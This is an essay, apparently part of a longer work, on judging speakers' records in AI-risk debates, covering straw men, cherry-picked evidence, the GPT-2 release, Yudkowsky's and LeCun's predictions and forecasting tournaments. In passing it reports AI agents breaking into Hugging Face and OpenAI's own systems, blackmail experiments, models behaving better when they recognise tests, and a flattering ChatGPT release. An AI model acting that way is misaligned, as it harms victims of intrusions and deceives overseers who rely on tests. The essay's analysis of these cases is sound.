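In the second study, condemning a wrong improved someone's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". In the third, people thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who did it and denied it. The fourth included "honest hypocrites", who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the last study, confessing to a different, equally serious wrong didn't help, presumably because it left the false impression in place.

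Jordan and her co-workers measured how much people liked and trusted the speaker and how they expected the speaker to behave, not whether hypocrisy makes people think cheating is acceptable. Their results suggest why an executive who openly says "this is dangerous and I am building it" might provoke less anger than one who condemns rivals for recklessness and secretly takes the same risks. But the open executive isn't necessarily more likely to be right about the danger.

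People may also look for hypocrisy because they dislike the message. Pillow and colleagues collected 201 stories from students about hypocrites, which commonly involved a threat to the teller or someone else, such as rejection, control or betrayal. In a second study, with 237 people, those who felt more threatened were more likely to see a person as hypocritical and to reject that person's advice. These are correlations, so the hypocrisy may have caused the feeling of threat. Still, people who notice inconsistency only in their opponents have a reason to check their own side for it.

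People can judge a speaker more harshly for admitting that a principle has exceptions than for breaking it. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 people. Speakers who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, fared worse than hypocrites who said it is never acceptable. The researchers suggest in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that this helps explain why hypocrisy is so common. Unlike the honest hypocrites in Jordan's study, who upheld the rule and admitted breaking it, the speakers who accepted some lying questioned the rule itself.

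If people judge companies in the same way, a developer that says "we will pause unless a competitor is ahead" may look less principled than one that promises to pause and later doesn't. The conditional statement is more useful for predicting what the developer will do, but the unconditional promise may be better for the developer's reputation until it has to pause.

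## How can an opponent's account of a record mislead?

Most people hear about a speaker's broken promises, contradictions and wrong predictions from someone who disagrees with that speaker. Few readers have gone through everything OpenAI has announced since 2019, or everything Yudkowsky has written. An opponent who wants to discredit either can misstate what they said, or accurately quote only the worst parts. Selective quotation is harder to catch because every sentence in it may be true.

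### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A straw man is a distorted version of someone's claim that is easier to refute than the real one. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, define it as misrepresenting an opponent's position in order to refute the opponent. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, give the example of a philosopher who reports a suggestion that her professional association change its expensive and stressful job interviews. A colleague replies that it would be wrong to abandon the system completely, which nobody had proposed. Similarly, if a researcher asked for outside testing before each release, a developer who replied that banning AI would be a mistake would be attacking a straw man.

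Talisse and Aikin's *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006) added a form of the fallacy in which the critic need not alter anyone's words. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) explains that the critic chooses a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the strength of the whole opposition. Philosophers now call this a weak man, and also use the term for choosing a person's weakest argument. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, a woman gives several reasons for buying local food, including that it needs less transport and supports local farms. Her critic replies that the transport savings amount to very little fuel, and calls the whole movement ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he hasn't answered her argument about supporting local farms.

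An opponent could easily give a misleading account of MIRI's 2026 memo on developers' limited control by discussing only its blackmail experiments. A critic could fairly call those experiments contrived, but would still have to answer the memo's evidence that some models recognise tests and behave better in them.

A hollow man is a silly view that a critic invents and attributes to a vague group. Aikin and Casey think phrases such as "some say" are often a sign of one. They cite a 2012 column in which Peggy Noonan described the crude attitude of "some left-wing men" towards women without naming anyone who held it. Similarly, a columnist might write that "some people think their chatbot is planning a nuclear war". Speakers sometimes leave out names for good reasons, such as politeness, so an unnamed opponent may still be real, but the columnist should be able to name one if asked.

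Aikin and Casey don't think any of these tactics is always a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a pupil that he sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to help him improve. Someone may answer the worst argument first just to get it out of the way. Aikin and Casey object when a speaker uses a distorted, weak or invented opponent to end the discussion early and make the other side look unworthy of a reply.

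This standard can be hard to apply to a movement with no agreed position. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wanted to answer people who say that their AI company, Mechanize, will help destroy the world. They found no standard argument for this view, so they chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to one. They object that the book relies on parables and on an analogy with evolution. They argue that training adjusts all of an AI's parameters directly, whereas evolution could shape the brain only through genes, so developers should be able to predict the result much better than the analogy suggests.

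The book was a reasonable choice because it is prominent and presents the most alarming version of the case. But even if Barnett and colleagues are right about evolution, they haven't answered Leike and Sutskever's argument about supervision. Readers would be treating Yudkowsky and Soares as a weak man if they concluded from the essay that nobody has a good reason to worry.

The essay may also contain a straw man. Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. But they also quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares describe a period when AI is still too weak to succeed, and an AI in that position might have no reason to plot. Barnett and colleagues could answer that a theory compatible with both plotting and no plotting can't be tested, which is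 their main complaint and a fair one. Readers can judge for themselves, since the essay includes the passage.

Supporters distort records as well. Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for a version of someone's argument that is stronger than the original. In a 2012 interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. That claim was easier to defend than Cantor's, and it made the interviewer, who had correctly mentioned the increases, look ignorant. An admirer of Anthropic could do the same by describing its 2023 policy as a promise to think carefully about pausing. Critics who quoted the actual promise would seem to have misread it.

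### Five misses out of fifty

Filtered evidence consists of true facts chosen by someone who wants a particular conclusion. Suppose a commentator has made 50 predictions whose outcomes are known, and a critic prints five that turned out wrong. The reader wants to know whether the commentator is right 80% of the time or only half the time.

Out of 50 predictions, a commentator who is right 80% of the time will have about 10 misses, and one who is right half the time will have about 25. The critic could list five misses in either case. The better commentator has a 98% chance of having at least five, and the worse one is practically certain to have that many, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.02. A reader who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that this is the worse commentator at 50.5%.

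The same list would be devastating if the critic had drawn five of the 50 predictions at random and all five were wrong:

P(five misses | right half the time) = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%

P(five misses | right 80% of the time) = 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

The worse commentator is about 98 times as likely as the better one to produce these results, so the reader should be 99% sure that they came from the worse commentator.

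The list can also count in the commentator's favour. If the critic checked all 50 predictions and printed every miss, the other 45 must have been right. That would be very unusual for someone who is right 80% of the time, and almost impossible for someone who is right half the time.

| How the critic arrived at the five misses | What the reader should conclude |
|---|---|
| Picked them from all the misses | Almost nothing |
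| Drew five predictions at random | About 98 to 1 that it is the worse commentator |
| Printed every miss among the 50 | About 16 million to 1 that it is the better commentator |

The enormous last figure depends on assuming that the predictions are independent and that there are only these two kinds of commentator. Even without those assumptions, if a hostile critic has searched thoroughly and found little, the speaker's record is probably good.

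Readers seldom know how a critic chose the examples, but when a list contains only misses, they should assume that the critic picked them unless there is good evidence of a random draw. A random draw of five would contain only misses about once in 32 attempts for the worse commentator and about once in 3,000 for the better one, whereas a critic looking for five misses can nearly always find them.

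A hand-picked list of misses can still be informative if it is long relative to the number of predictions made. A commentator who is right 80% of the time has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing 20 or more out of 50 predictions, while one who is right half the time has a 94% chance. Twenty misses out of 50 would therefore be strong evidence even if the critic had left out every success. Twenty misses out of 500 would show almost nothing.

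Yudkowsky made the same point with a coin in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If his rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. The listener has to consider how the speaker chose which flips to report, as well as how those flips landed.

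### When opposing sides bring out the truth

One remedy for a one-sided account is to hear from the other side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined when this works. They assumed that each party could leave things out but couldn't get away with a false statement.

Hearing both sides isn't always enough. If the commentator's supporter answers the critic by printing five correct predictions, the reader learns almost nothing, because reliable and unreliable commentators would both have plenty of correct and incorrect predictions. The reader learns more if both sides know the full count and can prove it. The supporter will want to publish the count if the commentator was right 40 times out of 50, and the critic will want to if it was only 25. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between informed parties can make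 up for a reader's ignorance if their interests are sufficiently opposed, since somebody will then want to correct any wrong conclusion.

They also found that a well-informed reader may not need a second party. If readers know that the supporter has the full count and wants the commentator to look good, they can take a refusal to publish it as a sign that the record is bad. Publishing an average record is then better than letting readers imagine a terrible one. This works only if readers know that the count exists.

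Disputes about AI often fail to meet these conditions. A developer usually has the only complete record of its failures, so its critics can't correct a misleading selection from it. Rival developers know more than the public about how such failures happen, but they may also prefer that the public believe the failures are rare. The attack on Hugging Face was unusual because the victim had its own evidence and published it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

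### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

People who think AI companies exaggerate danger often mention GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. As they usually tell it, OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release" and then released it nine months later without any disaster.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, was more cautious than that. OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model and a technical paper, but withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It called its decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. It also acknowledged that some other researchers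 could reproduce the work.

OpenAI also disclosed GPT-2's weaknesses, such as sometimes writing about fires burning under water. The model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical ones.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The Guardian's headline that day included the words "may be", but The Independent's headline the next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), did not. The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?* quoted OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, as "not sounding the alarm", though he added that another two or three years of progress might change that. Later in 2019, IFLScience wrote that GPT-2's creators had described it as too dangerous to release. By 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2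 to Claude Mythos* put the phrase in quotation marks and said OpenAI had declared it.

The summary has some basis, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse thinks releasing it would be too risky for now. But it leaves out OpenAI's uncertainty and the kind of harm the company feared. Someone who hears the phrase today may think OpenAI predicted a catastrophe, which makes the company look much more foolish than if it had worried about spam and fake news.

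OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion. The Next Web criticised it for presenting two separate stories to the press as one, and criticised journalists for headlines that were shallower than their reporting. IEEE Spectrum called the media's reaction overblown, but noted that some people objected to OpenAI's self-promotion.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. In May 2019 it published a version about a quarter of the full size and shared the larger ones with selected partners. Solaiman (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explained that the gaps between releases gave people time to analyse the risks and benefits. According to a timeline OpenAI published in August, Hugging Face also decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and researchers in Seattle held back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar system.

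When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it couldn't know about every threat. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release it. Other partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low for the detector to be relied on alone.

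A sceptic can quote that report on the lack of evidence of misuse and leave out the propaganda, and a defender of OpenAI can do the reverse. The lack of evidence also has several possible explanations. The model may have been fairly harmless, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without OpenAI finding out.

### Two later accounts of the GPT-2 decision

In July 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the AI researcher John Thickstun discussed GPT-2 in The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*. He wrote that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too risky to release, that this had generated hype, and that Microsoft had invested $1 billion five months later. He saw this as an early example of a pattern in which OpenAI proclaims that AI is dangerous so that investors will think it is powerful.

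Thickstun is right that OpenAI had something to gain. But Microsoft's investment doesn't show that the fears were insincere, or even that they attracted the money. To establish a pattern, he would also need to count the times OpenAI played down a risk or didn't mention one. In April 2025, for example, it launched the flattering version of ChatGPT without any warning. He also recalls that researchers like him couldn't learn much about GPT-2 without access to it, but he doesn't mention the smaller model or the technical paper that OpenAI released.

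The Hugging Face attack is a weak example of self-promotion, because the victim reported it first. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. That might persuade investors that the models were powerful, but it would also show them that OpenAI couldn't secure its own systems. Thickstun wrote before METR and OpenAI published their detailed reports in August, and he didn't deny that the attack had happened. He also argued that defenders need access to strong AI, because Hugging Face couldn't use leading American models to analyse the break-in and had to use a Chinese one. That argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives or its statements in 2019.

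Anthropic's decision in 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners revived the comparison with GPT-2. The Decoder pointed out that the cases differed in an important way because Anthropic described specific security flaws the model had found, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It quoted Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was justified this time.

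Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has accused the company of distorting the story of GPT-2, whose 2019 announcement he helped write. According to Fortune (2025), he objected in March 2025 to a new OpenAI document that linked the company's caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AGI (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work) would arrive in a sudden jump. Brundage said that "none of it" had rested on that belief, that OpenAI had released the model incrementally, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He worried that the new account would make people who raise concerns look alarmist unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

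The original announcement supports Brundage on the main point. OpenAI listed only harms that people might cause with a system like GPT-2, none of which required a sudden jump in AI. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected safety concerns to restrict its publishing more in future, and hoped that its experiment would inform later decisions. So it was partly practising for stronger systems, though it also had reasons to be careful with this one. Brundage has an interest in defending a decision he helped make, and OpenAI has an interest in making its current approach look like an improvement, but readers can check both accounts against the announcement.

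### How persuasive these attacks are

An opponent who attacks a scientist personally may lower trust in a claim as much as one who finds a fault in the data. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked 439 students and then 199 other adults how they viewed scientific claims. Each claim came with an attack on its evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. The personal attacks seemed to lower people's opinion of the claims about as much as the attacks on the evidence did. Accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest also seemed as effective as accusing them of fraud.

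Some of this may be reasonable, since readers who can't inspect the data have to rely on the scientist. But fraud means the data are false, while a conflict of interest only gives the scientist a motive to mislead. If people respond to both accusations the same way, a critic can discredit an AI safety study by saying who paid for it, which is much easier than finding a mistake in it. Bhatia and Oaksford found that people were very sensitive to whether a personal attack was relevant, so the Barnes result may not hold for every kind of accusation.

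In *The persuasiveness of the straw man rhetorical technique* (2009), Bizer, Kozak and Holterman had people read arguments about civic proposals. Some arguments included a straw man of the opposing side. They also varied whether a proposal would take effect nearby or far away, so that some readers had more at stake. The straw man was more persuasive to readers with little at stake, probably because they had less reason to think carefully about the arguments. Most people who come across a one-line summary of what OpenAI said in 2019 also have little at stake.

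### Checking an account of a record

Aikin and Casey (2017) argue in *Straw man* that readers can detect a straw man only if they know the correct version of the position. The first thing to check is therefore the original wording, including any qualifications the summary left out and what the speaker was responding to. With GPT-2, this takes a few minutes and shows that OpenAI described its decision as an experiment it wasn't sure about.

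Checking everything a speaker has predicted takes longer than reading an opponent's list, and often nobody has compiled the full record. But readers can take a small sample using a rule chosen before they see the results, such as the first ten predictions the speaker made in a particular year. Ten predictions chosen this way are better evidence of the speaker's accuracy than a much longer list of mistakes picked by an opponent. The sample also needs to include the kind of statements readers care about, since someone who is good at predicting what AI will be able to do may be bad at predicting when.

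A list of someone's mistakes is easier to judge when readers know who chose the examples and how. This applies to the researcher Ben Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's mistakes, and also to any list of successes that a company publishes about itself. A critic who says they read every prediction from 2015 to 2020 and counted the misses gives readers a figure they can use and check. If the critic can't say how many predictions they looked through, readers can still look up the individual mistakes, but they can't tell how often the speaker is wrong.

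## Do wrong predictions and false alarms discredit a speaker?

In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The essay alarmed many readers, although it contained few new arguments. Ben Garfinkel, an AI risk researcher, thought people were adopting Yudkowsky's view because they trusted him. He responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which lists predictions by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel thought should make people trust him less.

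### Yudkowsky's predictions

Garfinkel considered two of the failures fairly clear. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team, which later became MIRI, also began work on Flare, a programming language that, according to its documentation, would solve problems no other language realistically could.

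Other examples depend on how one judges the arguments. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small group in a basement who, with a few deep insights and little computing power, write an AI that improves its own code and soon transforms the world. Hanson thought that computing power and data would matter more, and recent AI has needed enormous amounts of both. Hanson had also praised Cyc, an attempt to give computers common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's early arguments had too many gaps to justify his estimate at the time of a roughly 50% chance of doom. He added that Yudkowsky later relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

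Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He described his own examples as cherry-picked and gave himself about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something.

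In reflections posted after a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly supported his conclusion, because he had never weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's experience and originality. He said he would have toned down his discussion of how suddenly AI might advance, and perhaps dropped the coherence example. While reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and he used the examples that came to mind first. He had considered calling them representative but decided he couldn't defend that. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

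This list is more informative than most hand-picked lists, which are usually poor evidence of how often someone is wrong. Hardly anyone makes more than a handful of predictions that a technology will transform or destroy the world by a certain date, so two failures could be a large share of Yudkowsky's total. The two failed predictions also closely resemble the one that readers want to assess.

### What his defenders said

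Some readers thought it unfair to bring up such old opinions. One compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2002 and had called the AI forecast "only a guess". Garfinkel answered that very few 20-year-olds decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working to prevent it.

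A disowned prediction still counts in a forecaster's record, but a forecaster who has understood a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel had found Yudkowsky's explanation of why he took so long to worry about AI, but no explanation of why his dates had been so wrong. Yudkowsky has written about those dates in an imaginary dialogue that is easy to miss. In it he made fun of "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected superhuman AI in 2020 and a nanotechnology war before 2015. He explained that in 1999 he hadn't yet read the research on biased judgement, and that almost nobody was attaching probabilities to such forecasts. He admitted the error there, but didn't say how he has allowed for the same tendency in his present estimates.

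Another reader argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. People who never say anything bold have no bold failures. This reader agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but proposed correcting for it and then still giving his views a lot of weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research plan, while other researchers give them 10%. A listener could halve his figure to 45%, then give it 30% of the weight and the others 70%:

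0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% ≈ 20%

Listening to Yudkowsky would double the estimate, even after a severe discount. The reader thought an adviser's exact probabilities seldom matter much, because the value is in learning which ideas to take seriously.

A third participant disagreed, using funding for pandemic prevention as an example. Someone who thinks AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone should expect work to prevent human extinction from disease to matter in only one future in 10,000, while someone who puts the chance below 50% should expect it to matter in more than half. The two would spend money very differently, even if they agreed on every idea worth studying.

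Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original but thought this had limited bearing on how far to trust his probability estimates. The first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may become attached to an idea, and some are early because they believed it before the evidence supported it. Yudkowsky is worth reading for his originality, but his failed forecasts are a good reason not to share his near-certainty.

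Other readers didn't want to discuss Yudkowsky's credibility at all, because he had set out his arguments at length and anyone could answer them. Focusing on the arguments is good advice for people who can assess them. Garfinkel replied that someone with only ten hours to form a view about the risks of nanotechnology should probably spend most of them finding out what informed people believe and how much to trust those people, because ten hours isn't enough to learn the chemistry. He agreed that something would be wrong if a community's most engaged members devoted more than about a fifth as much space to reputations as to arguments.

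### A sceptic's record

Yann LeCun has made confident predictions in the other direction. In the January 2022 *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text explains it, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. Because LeCun had said that the information wasn't in the text at all, those answers count against his prediction even if a right answer in words isn't real understanding.

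Two years later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued more broadly that what we learn in the first few years of life has nothing to do with language. He estimated that a person would need 170,000 years to read the text used to train a large model, but that a four-year-old has already received far more data through the eyes, about a million billion bytes.

Listeners can check LeCun's figure for the visual data a child receives in four years without knowing his record. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, an annotated version of the interview, calculates that if the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second and a child is awake for 16 hours a day, the total is about 1.7 million billion bytes, close to LeCun's figure. But another estimate of the nerve's capacity is ten times lower, and the amount of useful information in the signal is probably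 much smaller still. So the arithmetic is right, but its main input is uncertain, and a reader may also doubt that raw quantity is what matters.

The table example is one failure that critics remember, so it can't show how often LeCun is wrong. But a single counterexample is enough to refute "never", which gives listeners reason to discount his other flat denials about what language models can learn, much as they have reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom.

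### "The AI people have been right a lot"

Dylan Matthews used to be a sceptic too. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways of doing good. He heard more about AI than about global poverty, and wrote an article criticising this. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was obviously wrong.

Matthews had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted arguments that took several leaps of imagination. Meanwhile, people he met at the conference staked their careers on AI, including Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. Matthews also praises two forecasters from the same circle, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for AI in 2025 were very accurate,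 though they underestimated how much money AI companies would make.

This is good evidence against dismissing a forecast because it sounds strange, but weaker evidence about danger. Matthews says that the people he met in 2015 had different views of the risks but were all open to the idea that AI could improve quickly and change society. Someone can be right about that and wrong about extinction. His examples are also selected, since people who bet their careers on AI and succeeded are easier to remember than those who bet on something that failed. He mentions one group of futurists, the Extropians, whose speculation went badly wrong. He also now works for a foundation that funds work on AI risk, which gives him a reason to think well of it, although admitting he was wrong was presumably unpleasant.

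People worried about AI also disagree about which of them have a good record. Yudkowsky has ridiculed colleagues who in 2021 expected human-level AI around 2050, and has said their mistake is obvious in retrospect. One reply was that calling something obvious afterwards adds nothing to the evidence. Listeners should credit forecasters for what they said beforehand.

### A forecasting tournament

Asking many people the same questions in advance avoids most of the problems with hand-picked examples. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

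Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
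| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1 (dividing each expert figure by the superforecasters' figure and multiplying the four ratios). But faster progress than expected probably caused all four, so the evidence is closer in strength to a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

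*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with similar results, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on one platform underestimated progress most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

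Experts did worse elsewhere in the tournament. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly, and predicting no change works well on such questions. The same rule would also be right about catastrophes until the first one happened.

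### Short-term accuracy and long-term fears

The correlations between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Near-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose fears about the coming century to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

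This result compares forecasters' short-term accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100, not with the accuracy of those estimates, which nobody can check until much later. It supports neither sceptics who say that good forecasters aren't worried nor worried people who say that they are. But it doesn't show that high and low estimates are equally good. The correlation could be zero even if the best forecasters clustered around the right figure, as long as the worst ones scattered evenly above and below it.

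In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave participants four months and a financial reason to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's mind much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The researchers suspect that people look harder for evidence that suits them when they can't be embarrassed by being proved wrong. A more charitable explanation is that someone who expects disaster in 2060 has no reason to forecast anything unusual for 2024.

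In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. More of the tournament's questions will also have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

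### When a false alarm is worth raising

In the fable, the boy who cried wolf was lying. People now use the phrase for anyone who honestly raises an alarm about something that turns out fine, which is a very different fault and may not be a fault at all. A warning can be worth acting on even if the harm probably won't happen. The condition is:

probability of harm × size of loss > cost of precaution

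In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, if losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as getting out of bed to check, the villagers should get up whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. If each alarm meant a 2% chance, 49 out of 50 alarms would be false, and the villagers should still get up every time. One writer on AI risk has argued from this that people shouldn't treat a single unfulfilled warning as a disgrace, because if they do, those who see real dangers will keep quiet until they are certain.

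The rule holds only if the precaution works. If checking on the sheep saves them only half the time, the chance of a wolf has to be twice as high to justify checking. The rule also requires that the people who take the precaution are the ones who would suffer the loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as an interrupted night for the shepherd but only 10 times as bad for his neighbours. Then the shepherd is right to shout even though his neighbours are right to stay in bed. Similarly, an AI company pays for delaying a release, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. The company may therefore sincerely consider a warning exaggerated even when the public should want the company to heed it.

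The rule is easy to abuse when the possible loss is very large, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by naming a big enough catastrophe. The probability of that catastrophe therefore needs its own support, and any new dangers the precaution creates should count against it.

### What a safe release proves

Suppose one adviser gives every new AI model a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and another gives it 0.1%. A company ignores both, releases a model without precautions, and nothing goes wrong. The cautious adviser had given that outcome a 95% chance and the relaxed one 99.9%, so it barely favours the relaxed one:

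0.999 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

More safe releases would separate them slowly.

| Safe releases in a row | Chance if the risk is 5% each time | Chance if the risk is 0.1% each time | Odds favouring the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 1.05 to 1 |
| 20 | 36% | 98% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 60 | 5% | 94% | 20 to 1 |

A listener who first trusted both advisers equally should give the relaxed one a 73% chance of being right after twenty safe releases. A single disaster would count far more than a safe release, favouring the cautious adviser by 50 to 1. If it came on the twenty-first release, the odds would be about 18 to 1 in favour of the cautious adviser, who had apparently raised twenty false alarms.

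The twenty safe releases might not change what the company should do. A 73% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 27% chance that it is 5% give an average risk of about 1.4%. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as the precaution, the precaution is worthwhile at that risk. It would stop being worthwhile after about 30 safe releases.

These figures are based on counting each release as an independent trial. Several models that differ only slightly are more like repeats of one trial, and the safety of weak models is little evidence that a much stronger one is safe. The calculation also applies only if the company ignored the warning. If it took precautions and nothing happened, both advisers could say they had expected this, and nobody could tell from the outcome whether the warning had worked or had been false.

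A disaster that doesn't happen counts much more against speakers who confidently predicted it than against those who gave it a small chance. Someone who gave it a 90% chance left only 10% for the outcome that occurred, so one non-event favours a relaxed adviser, who expected no disaster, by about 10 to 1. Yudkowsky's early nanotechnology forecast therefore counts against him, while someone who had called it a 5% risk would have lost almost no credibility. A speaker who says only that AI will go wrong one day can never be proved wrong, so the warning can't earn them any trust.

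Nobody would be left to record that a warning of human extinction had proved correct, so a person who gives such warnings can have only false alarms on that question, however good their judgement is. Listeners have to assess them on their other predictions or on their arguments.

### Tornado warnings

False alarms can do harm even when each one was justified, because people may stop listening. Tornado warnings provide evidence of this, since American forecasters issue them often and most are false. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate (a typical difference between areas) raised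 expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

The precaution rule therefore doesn't account for the way each false alarm slightly weakens the next warning. A forecaster should wait for a somewhat higher probability than the rule sets. But a forecaster who issues fewer warnings will miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties just by trading one kind of error for the other.

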